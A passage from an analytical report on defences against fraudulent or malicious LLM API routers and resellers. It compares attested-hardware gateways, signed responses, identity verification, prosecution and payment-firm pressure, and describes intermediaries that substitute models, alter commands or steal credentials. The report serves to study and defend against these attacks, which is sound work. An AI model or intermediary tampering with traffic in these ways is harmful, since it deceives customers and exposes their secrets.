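The guarantee ends when the enclave forwards the text. AEGIS assumes that the developer is honest, and in the OpenRouter test, the company that received the request next could read it as usual. The operator can still falsify its usage records. It can also observe the size and timing of the encrypted pieces of a reply, and earlier researchers have partly reconstructed replies from this information. A flaw in the hardware could break the protection entirely.

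AEGIS passes on requests for a model that the customer has already chosen, but a router that scores queries has to read them. Its classifier would therefore have to go inside the enclave as well, leaving customers with much more code to review. By one count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines of code, while OpenGradient's gateway, which puts more functions inside the enclave, has 10,434.

| Measure | What it proves | What it cannot prove | Is it in use? |
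|---|---|---|---|
| ads.txt | The website authorised this seller | The views are genuine | Yes, on 62% of the relevant popular sites by April 2019 |
| Signed response | The signer produced this reply or tool call | Nobody copied the request, or an open-weight host ran the right model | Liu and colleagues knew of no major developer using one in April 2026 |
| AEGIS | Reviewed code passed the text unchanged to an approved address | The developer is honest, or the bill is correct | Only as a prototype |

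Companies including OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala already offer gateways that run in attested hardware. According to Xie and colleagues, these gateways alter requests inside the enclave, and customers can verify the gateways only after sending their text. Apple and others offer sealed services that customers can check before sending anything, but only for the models those companies run themselves.

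### Identity checks

Advertising networks have also offered better terms in exchange for proof of identity. In 2008, LinkShare offered affiliates weekly payment if they supplied a legal name and tax number. A cheat who has given a real name has more to lose and finds it harder to return under another name.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began as a pilot in February 2026, similarly reduces the obstacles to legitimate work for security workers who verify their identity. It still forbids data theft, malware and unauthorised destructive testing. Teams that need more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only programme.

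The main benefit is fewer false alarms. In the earlier example, a classifier correctly flagged nine requests from misusers and wrongly flagged about 1,000 honest ones. If verified professionals had sent 800 of the honest requests, exempting those professionals would leave about 200 false alarms. About 1 in 23 flagged requests would then come from a misuser, instead of fewer than 1 in 100. With fewer requests to review, a human reviewer could examine each one more carefully.

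However, identity is weak evidence of intent. A real security worker can misuse access, and a criminal who steals a trusted account gets its privileges, which makes such accounts more valuable to thieves and resellers. A company therefore needs to keep monitoring verified users for sudden changes in how they use the model. Independent researchers and people without the accepted documents may also find it hard to qualify.

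Identity checks would also stop a user from opening dozens of accounts to avoid a spending cap. But a cheap writing assistant that asked every customer for a passport would lose more in sales than it loses to fraud. Requiring a payment card or a small deposit would be more proportionate.

### Prosecution and payment firms

Methbot, an advertising fraud that ran until late 2016, shows the scale at which prosecutors become interested and how long they take. Its operators used rented servers to imitate people watching video ads on well-known websites. Bashir and colleagues repeat an estimate that Methbot imitated more than 6,000 publishers and earned $5 million a day.

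In November 2018 the US Justice Department announced charges against eight men over Methbot and a related fraud called 3ve, which used infected home computers. Police abroad had already arrested three of the men. Prosecutors put the losses at more than $7 million for Methbot and more than $29 million for 3ve. Methbot's total was less than two days' income at the earlier estimate. That estimate may have been far too high, or it may have included money that prosecutors could not trace. In 2021 a US court sentenced Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, to ten years in prison.

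Few router attacks would justify that effort. A user who shifts $14.40 a day costs a company about $5,300 a year, so it would take more than 1,300 such users to match Methbot's $7 million. Attackers are more likely to put that effort into credential theft on the scale of the LiteLLM attacks.

Paid resellers depend on other companies, just as spammers relied on a few banks, so putting pressure on those companies could work faster. Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, where Liu and colleagues bought paid routers, could remove a seller or withhold its money after a developer or researcher showed that it was substituting models or changing commands. It is uncertain whether they would, and a seller could move to private chat groups and take payment in cryptocurrency.

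Payment pressure would not work on free routers, because they take no payment. Every theft that Liu and colleagues traced through a planted credential or wallet involved a free router, so this defence would miss the part of the market with the most observed theft.

Access to genuine models is another possible choke point, since a reseller of GPT-5 ultimately needs an account with OpenAI or one of its authorised hosts. Developers can close accounts that seem to serve many unrelated people. But a reseller that loses access can keep its customers by secretly switching them to an open-weight model. Closing accounts could therefore increase model substitution unless customers can detect it, for example through a signature.

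The table compares these defences by the attackers they affect and what they need in order to work.

| Defence | Attacker affected | Condition it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap for each customer | Users and outsiders who shift costs | Accounts that are expensive to multiply, or a cap tied to use or payment | Carries over well and needs no detection |
| Payment in arrears | Hosts that degrade models or inflate bills | A router that pays the hosts and has reliable tests | Promising for new hosts, impractical for leading developers |
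| Charge for refused requests | Misusers who make many automated attempts | Few false alarms, and attackers who pay their own bills | A minor deterrent that also costs honest users |
| List of authorised sellers | Resellers that pretend to be official | Customers or routers that check it | Some use for closed models, little for open ones |
| Signed responses | Intermediaries that change replies or substitute closed models | Developers that sign, and customer software that rejects unsigned replies | Strong against tampering, but leaves secrets exposed |
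| Router in attested hardware | Router operators that read or change traffic | Reviewed code, sound hardware and an honest next company | Strong for simple relays, harder for routers that score queries |
| Identity checks | Misusers and people with many accounts | Continued monitoring of verified users | Useful for high-risk work, excessive for cheap services |
| Prosecution | Large, organised operations | Traceable losses and cooperation between countries | Too slow and expensive for most router attacks |
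| Pressure on marketplaces and payment firms | Paid resellers | Evidence of cheating and willing platforms | Plausible but unproven, and misses free routers |
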